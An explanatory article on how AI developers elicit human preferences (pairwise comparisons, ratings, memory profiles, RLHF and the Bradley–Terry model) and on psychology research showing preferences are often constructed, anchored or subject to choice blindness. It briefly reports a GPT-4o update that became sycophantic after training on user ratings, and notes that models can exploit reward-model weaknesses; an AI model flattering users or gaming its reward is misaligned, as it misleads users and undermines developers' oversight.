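# Choice blindness and constructed preferences: how asking people what they want can mislead an AI

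## What an AI assumes when it asks people what they want

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking for choices, ratings or statements. Developers of AI systems depend on it because much of what they want from a system, such as tact or an explanation at the right level, has no correct answer to check against. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a paid participant who read a question about why Lucifer is called the "morning star", saw two AI-written replies, and chose the one that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page presented the other reply as the participant's choice and asked for a reason. This reply described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant did not object and praised it as "specific and accurate".

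Choice blindness is psychologists' term for failing to notice such a switch. The same person clicked in favour of one reply and, on the next page, argued for the other. A system that learned from the click would learn the opposite of one that learned from the argument, and neither record looks wrong. Ordinary data collection involves no deliberate swaps, but researchers use them to test how far an answer reflects a settled preference.

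### Four ways of asking

The most common method is the pairwise comparison, in which a paid worker, or annotator, reads a prompt and two candidate replies and picks the better one. Anthropic's 2026 system card for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the tasks such workers do. The method is attractive because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture on preference data, people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Lambert also shows how many design decisions affect the data. Anthropic's early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces annotators to favor one reply, while the public leaderboard now called Arena let people declare a tie. Most developers then reduce the responses to two labels, chosen and rejected, which erases the difference between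 a slight preference and a strong one.

A rating scores a single reply, for example from 1 to 5 or with a thumbs up or down. According to Lambert, developers mostly keep ratings as supplementary data, but ratings can also be used directly in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to the company's GPT-4o model that added users' thumbs up and down to the training signals. Together with other changes made at the same time, these ratings probably helped make the model so eager to please that OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Small trials beforehand had gone well because the users who tried the model liked it.

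A conversational assistant can also ask the user directly. Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, imagine a physical therapist and a patient who both ask how to treat lower back pain. The therapist wants anatomy and protocols and the patient wants plain instructions, but neither says so. Their system can ask five questions about fifteen possible criteria, such as level of detail. After each reply it updates its guess about the type of user, and it uses that guess to infer the user's preferences on the criteria it didn't ask about. How often assistants ask questions depends heavily on the set-up. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found that language models recognise ambiguous requests but rarely ask about them, whereas *Beyond expert users* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine clarifying questions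 when the simulated user could answer anything.

A stored profile is built from what people have said, though using one hardly looks like asking them what they want. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food, which ChatGPT may take into account when the user later asks what to have for lunch. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announces a 2026 redesign of this memory, describes a background process that builds a picture of the user from many past conversations. A summary page then lets the user correct or dismiss details. Like the page in Wu's experiment, it shows people a record of their own earlier answers, except that the record in the experiment was false. A user who leaves a line of the summary alone has in effect confirmed it, though the morning-star case gives some reason to question how reliable that confirmation is.

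### From comparisons to a training target

Comparisons enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rated or chose as better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard sequence. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good examples. Next they collect comparisons and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number. Then they adjust the language model so that its replies score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. They include the penalty because a model trained hard enough for high scores may exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting better at the task.

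Annotators never supply these scores. The reward model has to infer them from which reply beat which, and the usual bridge is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. With rA and rB as the scores of replies A and B:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 3 and 2 give the same prediction as 103 and 102.

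Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each choice pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, with a force equal to the probability the model assigned to the opposite result. If A's score is already 1 higher than B's, a choice of A pushes with a force of 0.27, and a choice of B pushes the other way with a force of 0.73. Unexpected choices therefore affect the scores most, which is useful when they add information about what people want but a problem when they are misclicks.

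The 73% could also mean that one person would pick A in 73 sittings out of 100, or that 73 people out of 100 would pick A every time and the other 27 never would. The formula treats these two cases alike. A result of 50% is even harder to interpret, because everyone may find the two replies equally good, or people may be clicking at random because nobody cares.

### The assumption underneath

All of this assumes that a preference exists before the question is asked, and that equivalent questions recover the same one. Wu calls such judgments "method-independent", meaning that scores from different annotators, wordings and contexts are interchangeable, so one annotation per pair is enough. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, find much the same model implicit in RLHF. Each person has a preference about a reply, the task captures it, and pooling recovers the true signal when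 annotators disagree. Criticism has mostly focused on the pooling, but Ghafouri and colleagues think it makes little sense to argue about how to combine preferences before checking that the answers are preferences.

This assumption predates chatbots. *Knowing What You Want* (2011), a chapter on measuring values, calls it an "article of faith" among students of judgment that people hold reasonably well-defined opinions and that careful questioning is a neutral tool for bringing them out. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, start instead from the premise that people cannot know what they want in every possible situation, so they have to construct specific preferences from more basic values.

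Bose and colleagues formalize the assumption by treating the user's preference profile as a hidden state, a question as an action, and the reply as an observation of the state. In this set-up, questions can reveal the profile but can't change or create it. Their method reached 80.8% alignment with users' preferences, against 68.5% for a rival trained by reinforcement learning. The users were simulated, each with a profile fixed in advance, so the result is decent evidence that the method finds preferences efficiently where they exist. It doesn't show whether a real patient with back pain had any view about, say, the use of analogies before the assistant brought it up. *Beyond expert users* criticizes earlier work for modeling users as experts on their own wants who can answer any question about any feature. Under that model, an assistant's best strategy is to bombard users with questions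 at the start.

Few specialists would defend the assumption as literally true. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are not ground truth the way labels in a mathematical dataset are, because people produce them under instructions and time pressure, and are sometimes unsure about the task. The classic justification for summing up someone's wants in one number is a 1947 theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The theorem requires preferences to meet several conditions, and Lambert thinks essentially none of them hold in RLHF.

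One of those conditions is transitivity. Suppose it fails, and annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 73% of the time. The formula represents a 73% preference as a score gap of 1, so the first two preferences would put A 2 points above C and predict that A beats C 88% of the time. In fact, A loses to C 73% of the time. The best the formula can do is give all three the same score and predict 50% for every pair, although the annotators had a clear preference in each.

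Still, the assumption is often a fair approximation. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that it roughly holds when annotators understand the criterion in the same way, have a stable view, and use an interface that does not distort that view. Many comparisons between a plainly good reply and a plainly bad one probably meet these conditions. The assumption is less reliable for judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where developers have little to go on except people's answers.

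### Error, construction and change

An answer may not reflect a prior, stable preference because of error, construction or change. In error, the person has a preference but misreports it, through haste or by misreading a scale. In construction, the person forms the answer when asked, from whatever considerations are then in mind. In change, the question alters what the person wants afterwards, so asking can make even an accurate answer out of date.

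There is no sharp line between a constructed preference and a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone who has no opinion on the matter. In the data that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, one annotator scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. It is hard to think of any consideration that could have produced those scores.

Another annotator in the same data scored an AI's neutral reply to the question "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 one time and 54 another. One possibility is that the 54 was a slip. In that case, asking several more times and averaging the scores, or screening out annotators who slip often, should reveal the real score.

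Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the case as a constructed preference. The reply could look balanced or evasive, and the score probably depended on which impression struck the annotator at the time. Averaging the scores gives 70.5, which matches neither judgment. Asking the same question again only produces more mixed scores. Asking about balance and evasiveness separately, and not combining the answers, would help.

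Or perhaps giving the 87 made the annotator think more about neutral replies and turn against them. In that case, both scores were correct when given, and asking again would be the worst remedy, because asking caused the change. To detect the effect, a researcher would need a comparison group that wasn't asked the first time, and to limit it, a developer would have to ask less. The two scores alone are consistent with any of these explanations. Ghafouri and colleagues match remedies to types of answer (exclude or downweight non-attitudes, redesign the question for constructed preferences, repair a faulty instrument), but their scheme has no category for preferences that change.

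Standard practice can largely handle errors in people's answers, because the Bradley–Terry formula is a model of noisy choice. If one label in ten flips at random, a true rate of 73% for A shows up as about 68.5%, and a score gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.78. A still leads, and more data make the lead more certain.

Unlike random error, the effect of wording on constructed preferences does not average out. Suppose 80% of annotators choose reply A over reply B when the instructions stress balance, but only 30% do when they stress directness. If half the labels come from each version, A wins with 55%. If three quarters come from the version that stresses directness, A falls to 42.5% and B wins. Collecting more data would make either figure more precise but wouldn't settle which reply people prefer, because the ranking depends on the mix of instructions. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that richer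 models with extra terms for annotators and items could account for some of this effect. They object that a single scale of noise still lumps together answers that carry no information about values and answers that carry some as long as the wording stays fixed.

The formula misses changes in people's preferences simply because its scores aren't tied to a point in time. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapping the face people had chosen for the one they had rejected influenced their later choices. A dataset that records each person's judgment of a pair only once can't show such a shift, whatever model a developer fits to it.

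## How people put together an answer when they are asked

Constructing a preference begins with the question, which brings some considerations to mind and leaves others out. Ghafouri and colleagues note in their review that people choose differently depending on whether doctors describe the same treatment as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% mortality rate. The form of the answer then affects how much each consideration counts. Someone who has to name a price thinks mostly in dollars, while someone who has to pick one of two options can compare them feature by feature. Finally, the person combines whatever is in mind into a tick, a number or a sentence, which looks the same as an answer recalled from memory.

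In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) argues that people construct their preferences when asked, citing two decades of experiments in which supposedly equivalent questions led to different answers. These results conflict with "procedure invariance", the assumption in rational choice theory that equivalent questions recover the same preference. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different methods produce different rankings. The best-known of these experiments involve bets.

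### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 male students to choose between bets in pairs like this one:

- Bet P: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- Bet $: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

The expected value of a bet is the average result per play over the long run. For Bet P it is 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95, and for Bet $ it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. The two are worth almost the same on average, but Bet P offers a nearly certain small win, while Bet $ offers an unlikely large one. Across all the pairs, the students chose the P bet about half the time. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest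 price at which they would sell it.

A P bet offered a good chance of a small win, and a $ bet offered a small chance of a larger one. Whenever they had chosen a P bet, 127 of the 173 students later put a higher price on the $ bet they had turned down, even though someone who prefers a bet should want more money for it. Psychologists call this preference reversal. Lichtenstein and Slovic found it again when they asked for buying prices, and again with 14 students who played the bets for real money on a roulette wheel.

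| Experiment | People | Price asked for | Stakes | Priced $ higher after choosing P | Priced P higher after choosing $ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 173 | Lowest selling price | Imaginary | 83% | 6% |
| 2 | 66 | Highest buying price | Imaginary | 51% | 27% |
| 3 | 14 | Lowest selling price | Real | 56% | 11% |

Carelessness is a poor explanation for the reversals, because careless people should slip in both directions about equally often. Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested this explanation with a model in which a share p of true preferences favor the P bet, p is the same in both tasks, and people misreport at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. To reproduce the first experiment's results, p × (1 − p) would have to equal 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25. It reaches 0.25 when p is one half, and the model then predicts that the two kinds of reversal are equally common.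 The students weren't indifferent between the bets either. When they rated the strength of their preferences from 1 to 4, the P bets they chose averaged 3.10 if they later reversed and 3.06 if they didn't.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think the difference arises because someone pricing an attractive bet starts from the prize, which is already in dollars, and lowers the figure to allow for everything else. Odds are hard to convert into dollars, so the adjustment is rough and often too small. Some students multiplied the prize by the chance of winning and ignored the possible loss. For the pair above, that shortcut gives $3.96 for P and $5.28 for $. It hardly affects the price of P, because a loss is so unlikely, but it inflates the price of $ by more than a third.

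A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and people can compare the odds and losses directly. Across the 49 pairs in the second experiment, choices and prices depended on different features of the bets. When the $ bet carried the larger possible loss, students chose P 73% of the time, but when P carried the larger loss, they chose P only 34% of the time. The size of the loss had no such effect on their prices. The more the $ prize exceeded the P prize, the more students put a higher price on $ (a correlation of 0.55), but the difference in prizes had almost no correlation with their choices (−0.03). One participant explained that a bet's worth to him changed when he considered it on its own "because it wasn't being compared with something".

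After the third experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 students whose prices had contradicted their choices and pressed them to reconsider. In one transcribed interview, the student had three times chosen a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600, but his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. He said he was satisfied with both his bids and his choices. Someone could exploit these answers by selling him the long shot for 550, swapping it for the safe bet he prefers, and buying that back for 400. He would then own neither bet and have 150 points fewer, and the trades could be repeated. Economists call this a money pump. Of the 11 students, six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about the money pump. Two refused, insisting that their original answers reflected their true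 feelings.

Lichtenstein and Slovic don't call this behavior irrational, because shortcuts save effort and people rarely face situations set up to exploit them. But a student's two sincere answers about which bet they prefer contradict each other, and there is no neutral third method for deciding between them.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to make the effect disappear in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979). They listed ways a psychologist's experiment could have produced it by accident, including trivial stakes, confusion, a bargaining habit of inflating selling prices, and participants' suspicion of psychologists. They then paid some participants according to the results of their bets, and asked some how much cash they considered equivalent to a bet, without mentioning selling. The reversals persisted and were at least as common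 among people playing for money. Grether and Plott still kept preference theory, arguing that no available alternative had similar scope.

### Arbitrary levels, orderly differences

In preference reversal, how people rank two options depends on how they are asked. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, found that people can also agree on a ranking while having very little idea how much they would pay for each option. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Psychologists call such a number an anchor. The students then stated the most they would pay, knowing that either answer might lead to a real purchase. Those whose numbers were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, against $16 in the bottom fifth. Yet more than 95%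 of the students valued the keyboard above a trackball, and a highly rated wine above a lesser one.

To explain this combination, Ariely and colleagues imagine a student who would accept any price from $5 to $30 for an ordinary wine and from $10 to $50 for a rare one. A price of $25 falls inside both ranges, so her tastes don't determine whether she buys. If she happens to accept $25 for the ordinary wine, she sets a precedent and must now value the rare wine at more than that. Her later answers will be consistent with each other, so her preferences will look stable to an observer.

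The same researchers then tested something without a market price, an unpleasant noise played through headphones. They asked 132 people how much they would need to be paid to hear it again. People whose first question had mentioned 10 cents wanted 40 cents on average, and those whose first question had mentioned 50 cents wanted 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. The gap didn't close over nine rounds, although by then everyone knew what they were pricing.

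In another experiment, each person priced three different sounds and was given a different anchor before each one. Some got 10, 50 and 90 cents in that order, and others got them in reverse. For the last sound, people who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents, although they had just considered 90. Those who had started at 90 asked for 63. The first anchor mattered more than the most recent one, as one would expect if people were staying consistent with their first answer.

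People may answer consistently because they already had a preference, or because they remember their first answer and stick to it, so consistency alone doesn't show that a preference existed before the question was asked. Screening annotators for consistency, as some researchers propose for AI training data, can't distinguish these cases unless the annotators have forgotten their first answers by the time they are asked again.

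Later experiments have often found smaller effects. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014), in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, reran the first noise experiment with 116 students in Bologna. The 50-cent group asked for about 29% more than the 10-cent group, roughly half the original gap, and the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.253). Like the original team, they had capped extreme answers, and without the cap the difference disappeared. They stress that theirs was one small experiment.

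Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, replied that the Bologna data were too imprecise to distinguish a sizable effect from none. Nearly half of the valuations were 10 cents or less, so a low anchor could not reduce them much. They are right about the imprecision, but that imprecision also means the data do little to support the original result.

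Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, found clear anchoring in three new experiments on what people would pay for ordinary products. An earlier team had found none, and they could not explain the discrepancy by differences in procedure. They also mention older studies in which 15% and 34% of participants thought their social security number was informative. Those people may have taken the number as a clue to the price, which is a more reasonable mistake than being swayed by a number they knew to be meaningless.

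Two meta-analyses found that people's answers shift toward a number they have just seen, called an anchor. Schley and Weingarten, in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 effect sizes from all kinds of judgments and found a large average effect of 0.825 standard deviations. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was random or when participants had money at stake. Maniadis, in *Anchoring in Economics*, pooled 53 studies of valuations and found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early studies, but did not detect any influence of incentives.

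The two analyses disagree about money, and evidence from actual customers doesn't support the early results. *Anchoring in Payment* (Jung, Perfecto and Nelson, 2016) reports 16 field studies with almost 22,000 people who could pay what they wanted, and found anchoring much less reliable than in hypothetical questions. The threefold gap for the keyboard is probably close to the largest anyone should expect. There is better support for the more modest claim that when people have only a vague range in mind, a number that looks like a hint can move their answer within it.

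### Opinions as a sample of what comes to mind

Survey researchers found a similar problem with political opinions. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, the political scientist Philip Converse reported in 1964 that when interviewers asked the same Americans the same questions years apart, their answers on several issues were so weakly correlated that many people seemed to be replying at random. Converse concluded that these people had no attitude to report. Later researchers suggested that such people answer anyway to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically.

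One of Converse's questions was whether the government should leave electricity and housing to private business. People's answers correlated about as strongly over four years as over two. If they had been gradually changing their minds, the correlation should have been weaker over four years. Converse thought that a small group held firm views and everyone else was in effect answering at random. Christopher Achen, another political scientist, objected in 1975 that vague questions could produce the same instability among people with settled views.

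John Zaller and Stanley Feldman proposed a different explanation in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992). They argued that people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. A question brings a few of these to mind, especially any the person has thought about recently, and the answer is roughly the average of those few.

Suppose a survey asks a resident whether her city should build a tram line. She has three reasons in favor (cleaner air, a quicker trip to work, less traffic noise) and two against (higher taxes, years of roadworks). If three of the five come to mind at random and the majority decides her answer, she will say yes 70% of the time, because seven of the ten possible sets of three contain at least two reasons in favor. If the survey asks her again months later, the probability that her two answers differ is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%.

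Now suppose the previous question was about local taxes, so taxes are certain to come to mind. That leaves two places for the other four points, and three of the six possible pairs include the roadworks. Her chance of saying yes drops to 50%. If the interviewer has also mentioned the roadworks, both objections come to mind with only one point in favor, and she always says no. She hasn't learned anything new or changed her mind about any of the five points.

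Converse's account implies that an unstable answer carries no information about what the person values, whereas Zaller and Feldman's implies that the resident's answers carry some, because over many occasions they reflect the balance of her considerations. A single yes is consistent with both accounts. A pair of contradictory answers doesn't settle which is right either, since people who answer by tossing a coin contradict themselves 50% of the time and the resident does so 42% of the time.

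### Whether there is a preference to discover

Plott came to think that such experiments test people too early. In his "discovered preference hypothesis", published in 1996, he proposed that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and incentives to discover them. In his account, their first responses to an unfamiliar task are impulsive and short-sighted. With repetition, their choices come to reflect what they want, and eventually people also take into account that others are choosing sensibly.

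The reversal experiments partly fit this. Among students who had chosen the P bet, reversals fell from 83% in the first experiment to 56% in the third, where students had real money at stake, practice rounds and reminders of their earlier answers. But the third experiment had only 14 students, and their reversals were still mostly in one direction. Nine of the 11 students whom Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed revised an answer. They may have discovered what they really wanted, or they may have given in to an interviewer whose comments, by the researchers' own account, became more and more directive.

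A better test is whether people who start from different anchors arrive at similar answers, as they should if practice uncovers a preference that was there all along. Ariely and colleagues tested this with an auction in which groups of six to eight people bid for the chance to be paid for hearing the noise. The three lowest bidders heard it, and each received a payment equal to the fourth-lowest bid. Over nine rounds, the bids within each group moved closer together, but groups that had started with a 10-cent anchor didn't converge with groups that had started at a dollar. The average payment per sound was 8 cents in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the dollar groups. This is evidence against Plott's hypothesis, although a 25-minute session with such a strange product isn't much practice.

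Itamar Simonson, who studies consumer choice, defends preexisting preferences in another way in *Will I Like a "Medium" Pillow?* (2008). Simonson accepts that context affects choices but argues that researchers have concentrated on how people compare options and neglected how much they like an option once they experience it. A shopper who sees soft, medium and firm pillows may take the medium one because it seems a safe compromise, but its comfort at night has little to do with what else was on the shelf. Simonson calls lasting dispositions to like certain things inherent preferences, and thinks they can lie dormant until a person encounters the right object, which may not exist yet.

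The noise experiments offer him some support. In one, people with high social security numbers demanded $5.76 on average to hear the noise, compared with $3.55 for people with low numbers. They then ranked the noise among other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk, and the anchor had no detectable effect on the ranking. They apparently knew how unpleasant the noise was but not how to convert unpleasantness into dollars. But in *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report cases in which people who had sampled an experience still had no prior sense of whether it was good or bad.

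According to *Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999), most researchers take a middle position: people construct their preferences when something is new to them, and those preferences become more stable with experience. That seems right, but it leaves open which questions count as new. For example, someone may have drunk wine for twenty years but never had to put a price on a bottle whose label gave no clue.

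### Which questions already have answers

In *Value Elicitation: Is There Anything in There?* (1991), Baruch Fischhoff describes a range of views about what people bring to a question. At one end, people have well-formed values on almost any topic, and the researcher only needs to avoid distorting them. At the other, they have only basic values, such as health or fairness, and must work out on the spot what these imply for the question. Between the two, people have partial perspectives, which are stable but don't cover the whole issue.

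Fischhoff also lists conditions that make people more likely to already have a formed value. It helps if the topic is familiar, matters to them, and has been discussed publicly. It also helps if the consequences are few, certain and similar in kind, and if they have already experienced them. Two other conditions are that they don't have to answer in conflicting roles, such as parent and taxpayer, and that the question takes a familiar form.

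By these standards, most people can say whether they want their usual coffee. Pricing a bet meets the standards less well, even though the odds are clear and the amounts are in dollars, because few people ever sell a bet. The tram question concerns a familiar and much-discussed kind of project, but its consequences are uncertain and hard to compare. An annotator picking the clearer of two recipes for a dish they often cook is in nearly the same position as the coffee drinker. Rating, from 0 to 100, how harmful a reply would be to a stranger in distress meets hardly any of the standards.

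A questioner who treats a formed value as unformed may bother people with needless explanations, or even talk them out of a view they had good reason to hold. The opposite mistake, treating an unformed value as formed, is harder to notice because people answer either way. *Measuring Labile Values*, a report on people whose values are poorly formed, warns that the questioner can introduce random error, systematic error or unduly extreme judgments.

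A person's place on Fischhoff's range can also differ between two questions about the same object. The business students already knew which of two wines they valued more, and could have used that view to rank them. But they had to form a new view to say what they would pay for either bottle, and their social security numbers could influence the amount.

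## Swapped choices that people do not notice

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test whether people recognize their own choice a few seconds after making it. They told 120 people that the experiment was about choice and facial attractiveness, then showed each of them 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. After six of the choices, the experimenter slid a photograph across the table and asked why the participant had chosen it. In three of those six cases, the photograph showed the woman the participant had not chosen.

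### The card trick

The experimenter had hidden a card behind each of the two photographs, and each card showed the face from the other photograph. When the participant pointed to their choice, the experimenter laid everything face down and slid the hidden card over to them, covering the original photograph with his sleeve. The participant could see neither face for about two seconds, then picked up the card and explained their choice with the wrong face in front of them. The swaps came at the seventh, tenth and fourteenth pairs, after people had got used to an uneventful task.

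Johansson and colleagues varied how long participants could look at each pair of faces and how alike the faces were, because more time and less similarity should make a swap easier to catch. Participants had two seconds, five seconds, or as long as they liked. The swapped faces were either moderately alike or quite different, with average similarity ratings of 5.7 and 3.4 on a ten-point scale.

Two people noticed the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, and excluding them left 118 people and 354 swapped trials. Participants gave some sign of noticing at the time in 46 of these trials, or 13%. Even participants who had unlimited time and saw dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% of the swaps. People noticed more swaps with unlimited time, but no more with five seconds than with two, and the similarity of the faces made no difference overall.

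Afterwards, the researchers asked everyone a series of increasingly pointed questions, such as whether anything about the pictures had seemed strange. They then revealed the trick and asked anyone who said they had noticed something to pick out the photographs they thought were wrong. The researchers counted correct picks as retrospective detections, and were lenient with people who also picked some genuine choices. Detections of every kind totaled 26%. This is probably an overestimate, because someone who has caught one swap starts looking for the next. When the researchers discarded everything after a person's first detection, the rate fell.

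Before revealing the trick, the researchers described such an experiment to participants who had voiced no suspicion and asked whether they would notice the swaps. Of those who had just missed all three, 84% thought they would notice.

### Reasons for the wrong face

Johansson and colleagues expected people's explanations of choices they hadn't made to be shorter, vaguer and less certain than explanations of their real choices, perhaps with some nervous laughter. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap scored each one from 1 to 5 for emotion, detail and certainty. Other raters noted whether the participant laughed, gave no reason, or spoke in the past or present tense.

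None of these measures distinguished explanations of real choices from explanations of swapped ones. The average length was 33 characters for real choices and 38 for swapped ones. Scores for emotion, detail and certainty were all near the middle of the scale, which left room for differences in either direction, so boredom doesn't explain the similarity. The one difference the raters found was that people were more likely to question their own motives after a swap, but they did so in only 5% of the explanations.

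The researchers then compared what people said with the two photographs. Some explanations could only be about the face in the participant's hand. For example, someone who had pointed to a blond woman explained the choice by saying that she had dark hair. Johansson (2006), in *Choice Blindness*, a doctoral thesis on these experiments, mentions a pair of earrings that only the rejected woman was wearing, so they can't have been the reason for the choice. Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely give reasons that cannot be the real ones.

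Other explanations could only be about the original face. A participant might say "because she smiled" while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Such a participant remembered a reason for the choice but still accepted the wrong photograph. Most explanations were less revealing. "She has a nice face," for example, could describe either woman, and the researchers assigned an explanation to one face only when all the raters agreed.

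The raters might have missed subtler differences, so Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) collected new explanations from 80 people for *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*. These participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers counted words and used latent semantic analysis, a statistical method that compares texts by their patterns of word use. They also encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute, hoping that invented reasons would run out sooner. Those explanations averaged 97 words, compared with 20 without encouragement. The researchers still found very few differences between 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. One person shown a swapped photograph said the woman reminded them of a good friend.

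The title of the 2006 paper refers to a 1977 article by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people have little direct access to the causes of their own behavior and explain it with plausible theories. Nisbett and Wilson could only show this by comparing groups, whereas a swap can expose a false explanation from one person on one occasion. Johansson and colleagues raise the more radical possibility that people normally confabulate, even about choices they really made, and that the claim that they explain their choices truthfully is the one that needs support.

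The results show that a detailed and confident explanation is poor evidence that the reason given had anything to do with the choice. They don't show that people usually invent reasons for their real choices. Someone holding a photograph of a pleasant face can easily describe what is pleasant about it, whether or not they chose it, so explanations of real and swapped choices could sound alike even if people usually remember their real reasons. The researchers also couldn't sort explanations of real choices into remembered and invented ones. When participants were holding the face they had chosen, "I liked her earrings" could be either.

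### Jam and tea

People rarely choose between strangers' faces, and may find them hard to describe. For *Magic at the marketplace* (2010), Hall, Johansson and colleagues therefore set up a tasting stand in a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, and posed as consultants checking the quality of the store's jam and tea. The 180 shoppers they recruited, aged 16 to 80, each compared two jams by taste and two teas by smell, rated how much they liked each one, and said which they preferred. The shoppers then sampled their choice again and explained it.

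For each shopper, the researchers swapped either the jam or the tea. They had glued pairs of small jars together at the base, with a lid at each end and a paper wrapper around the middle, so that each pair looked like one ordinary jar. Each pair held both jams, one at either end. While one experimenter asked the shopper about the first sample, the other screwed the lid back on and turned the jar over. When shoppers returned to their favorite, both jars had been turned over, so each offered the other flavor.

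Shoppers objected immediately in about 14% of the swapped trials for both jam and tea. In another 6% or 7%, they said at the end that they had noticed. Hall and colleagues also counted shoppers who remarked that the second sample was somehow stronger, weaker or sweeter, even if they never suspected a swap. This brought the total detection rate to 33% for jam and 32% for tea.

Unlike in the card trick, similarity affected how often people noticed the swaps. Shoppers caught more swaps between the least similar jams, cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, than between blackcurrant and blueberry. They also caught more swaps between less similar teas, but even with mango and the aniseed-scented Pernod, they detected fewer than half by any measure.

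The shoppers may have missed the swaps because they couldn't tell the samples apart. Hall and colleagues had asked them how easy it was to tell the difference, and the average ratings were 7.3 out of 10 for jam and 8.0 for tea. People who had missed a swap found it as easy as people who hadn't had one. These ratings are evidence against that explanation, but they aren't conclusive, because the shoppers were rating their own ability, and the 84% who expected to catch a swapped face show how far off such ratings can be. A blind test in which shoppers had to match a third spoonful to one of the first two would have been better evidence.

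The researchers also promised half of the shoppers a jar or packet of whatever they chose, expecting them to pay more attention if they had to take it home. The gift made no difference to detection for jam. For tea, detection was lower with the gift (20%) than without it (46%). Hall and colleagues suspect that some people without a gift claimed to have noticed more than they had. They acknowledge that a gift might also make people reluctant to complain.

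### Rejecting the face they wanted

In these experiments, people did what they meant to do and got the wrong result. *The right face at the wrong place* (Vogel, Hall and colleagues, 2024) also tested the reverse. Eighty people saw 38 pairs of faces on a computer, each pair for three seconds. Playing-card backs then covered the faces, and participants moved the cursor to the face they preferred. A face reappeared in that position, and they selected a reason for choosing it or pressed a button labeled "I actually prefer the other face".

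On some trials, the program switched the faces while they were covered. On others, it pushed the cursor off course, onto the face the participant didn't want. Sometimes it did both, so the cursor went to the wrong place but the face the participant wanted appeared there.

| Cursor | Face that appeared | Participants rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Went where they aimed | The one they wanted | 1.6% |
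| Went where they aimed | The other one | 23% |
| Pushed off course | The other one | 73% |
| Pushed off course | The one they wanted | 59% |

When the cursor went off course, people rejected the face they had wanted in 59% of trials, as confidently as they rejected the wrong face. They were also less likely to choose the face they had wanted when they saw the pair again later. Pushing the cursor off course raised rejections by at least 50 percentage points whichever face appeared, while showing the wrong face raised them by only 14 to 21 points.

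Vogel and colleagues suggest that participants may have followed a simple rule that if the cursor went to the wrong place, the face there couldn't be their choice. This is sensible because a stray cursor usually does select the wrong thing. But a clear memory of the preferred face would have overridden the rule, and most of the time that didn't happen.

### Politeness and trust

Hall and colleagues argue that shoppers really missed the swaps, rather than noticing them and being too polite to say so. Nobody should be embarrassed to say that a second spoonful of jam tastes different, and some shoppers did say this. After explaining the trick, the researchers gave shoppers a last chance to say they had noticed, when anyone eager to please would be tempted to claim they had. Participants were often surprised or disbelieving instead. Missing a swap also didn't lower shoppers' confidence in their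 choice, as it should have if they were hiding doubts.

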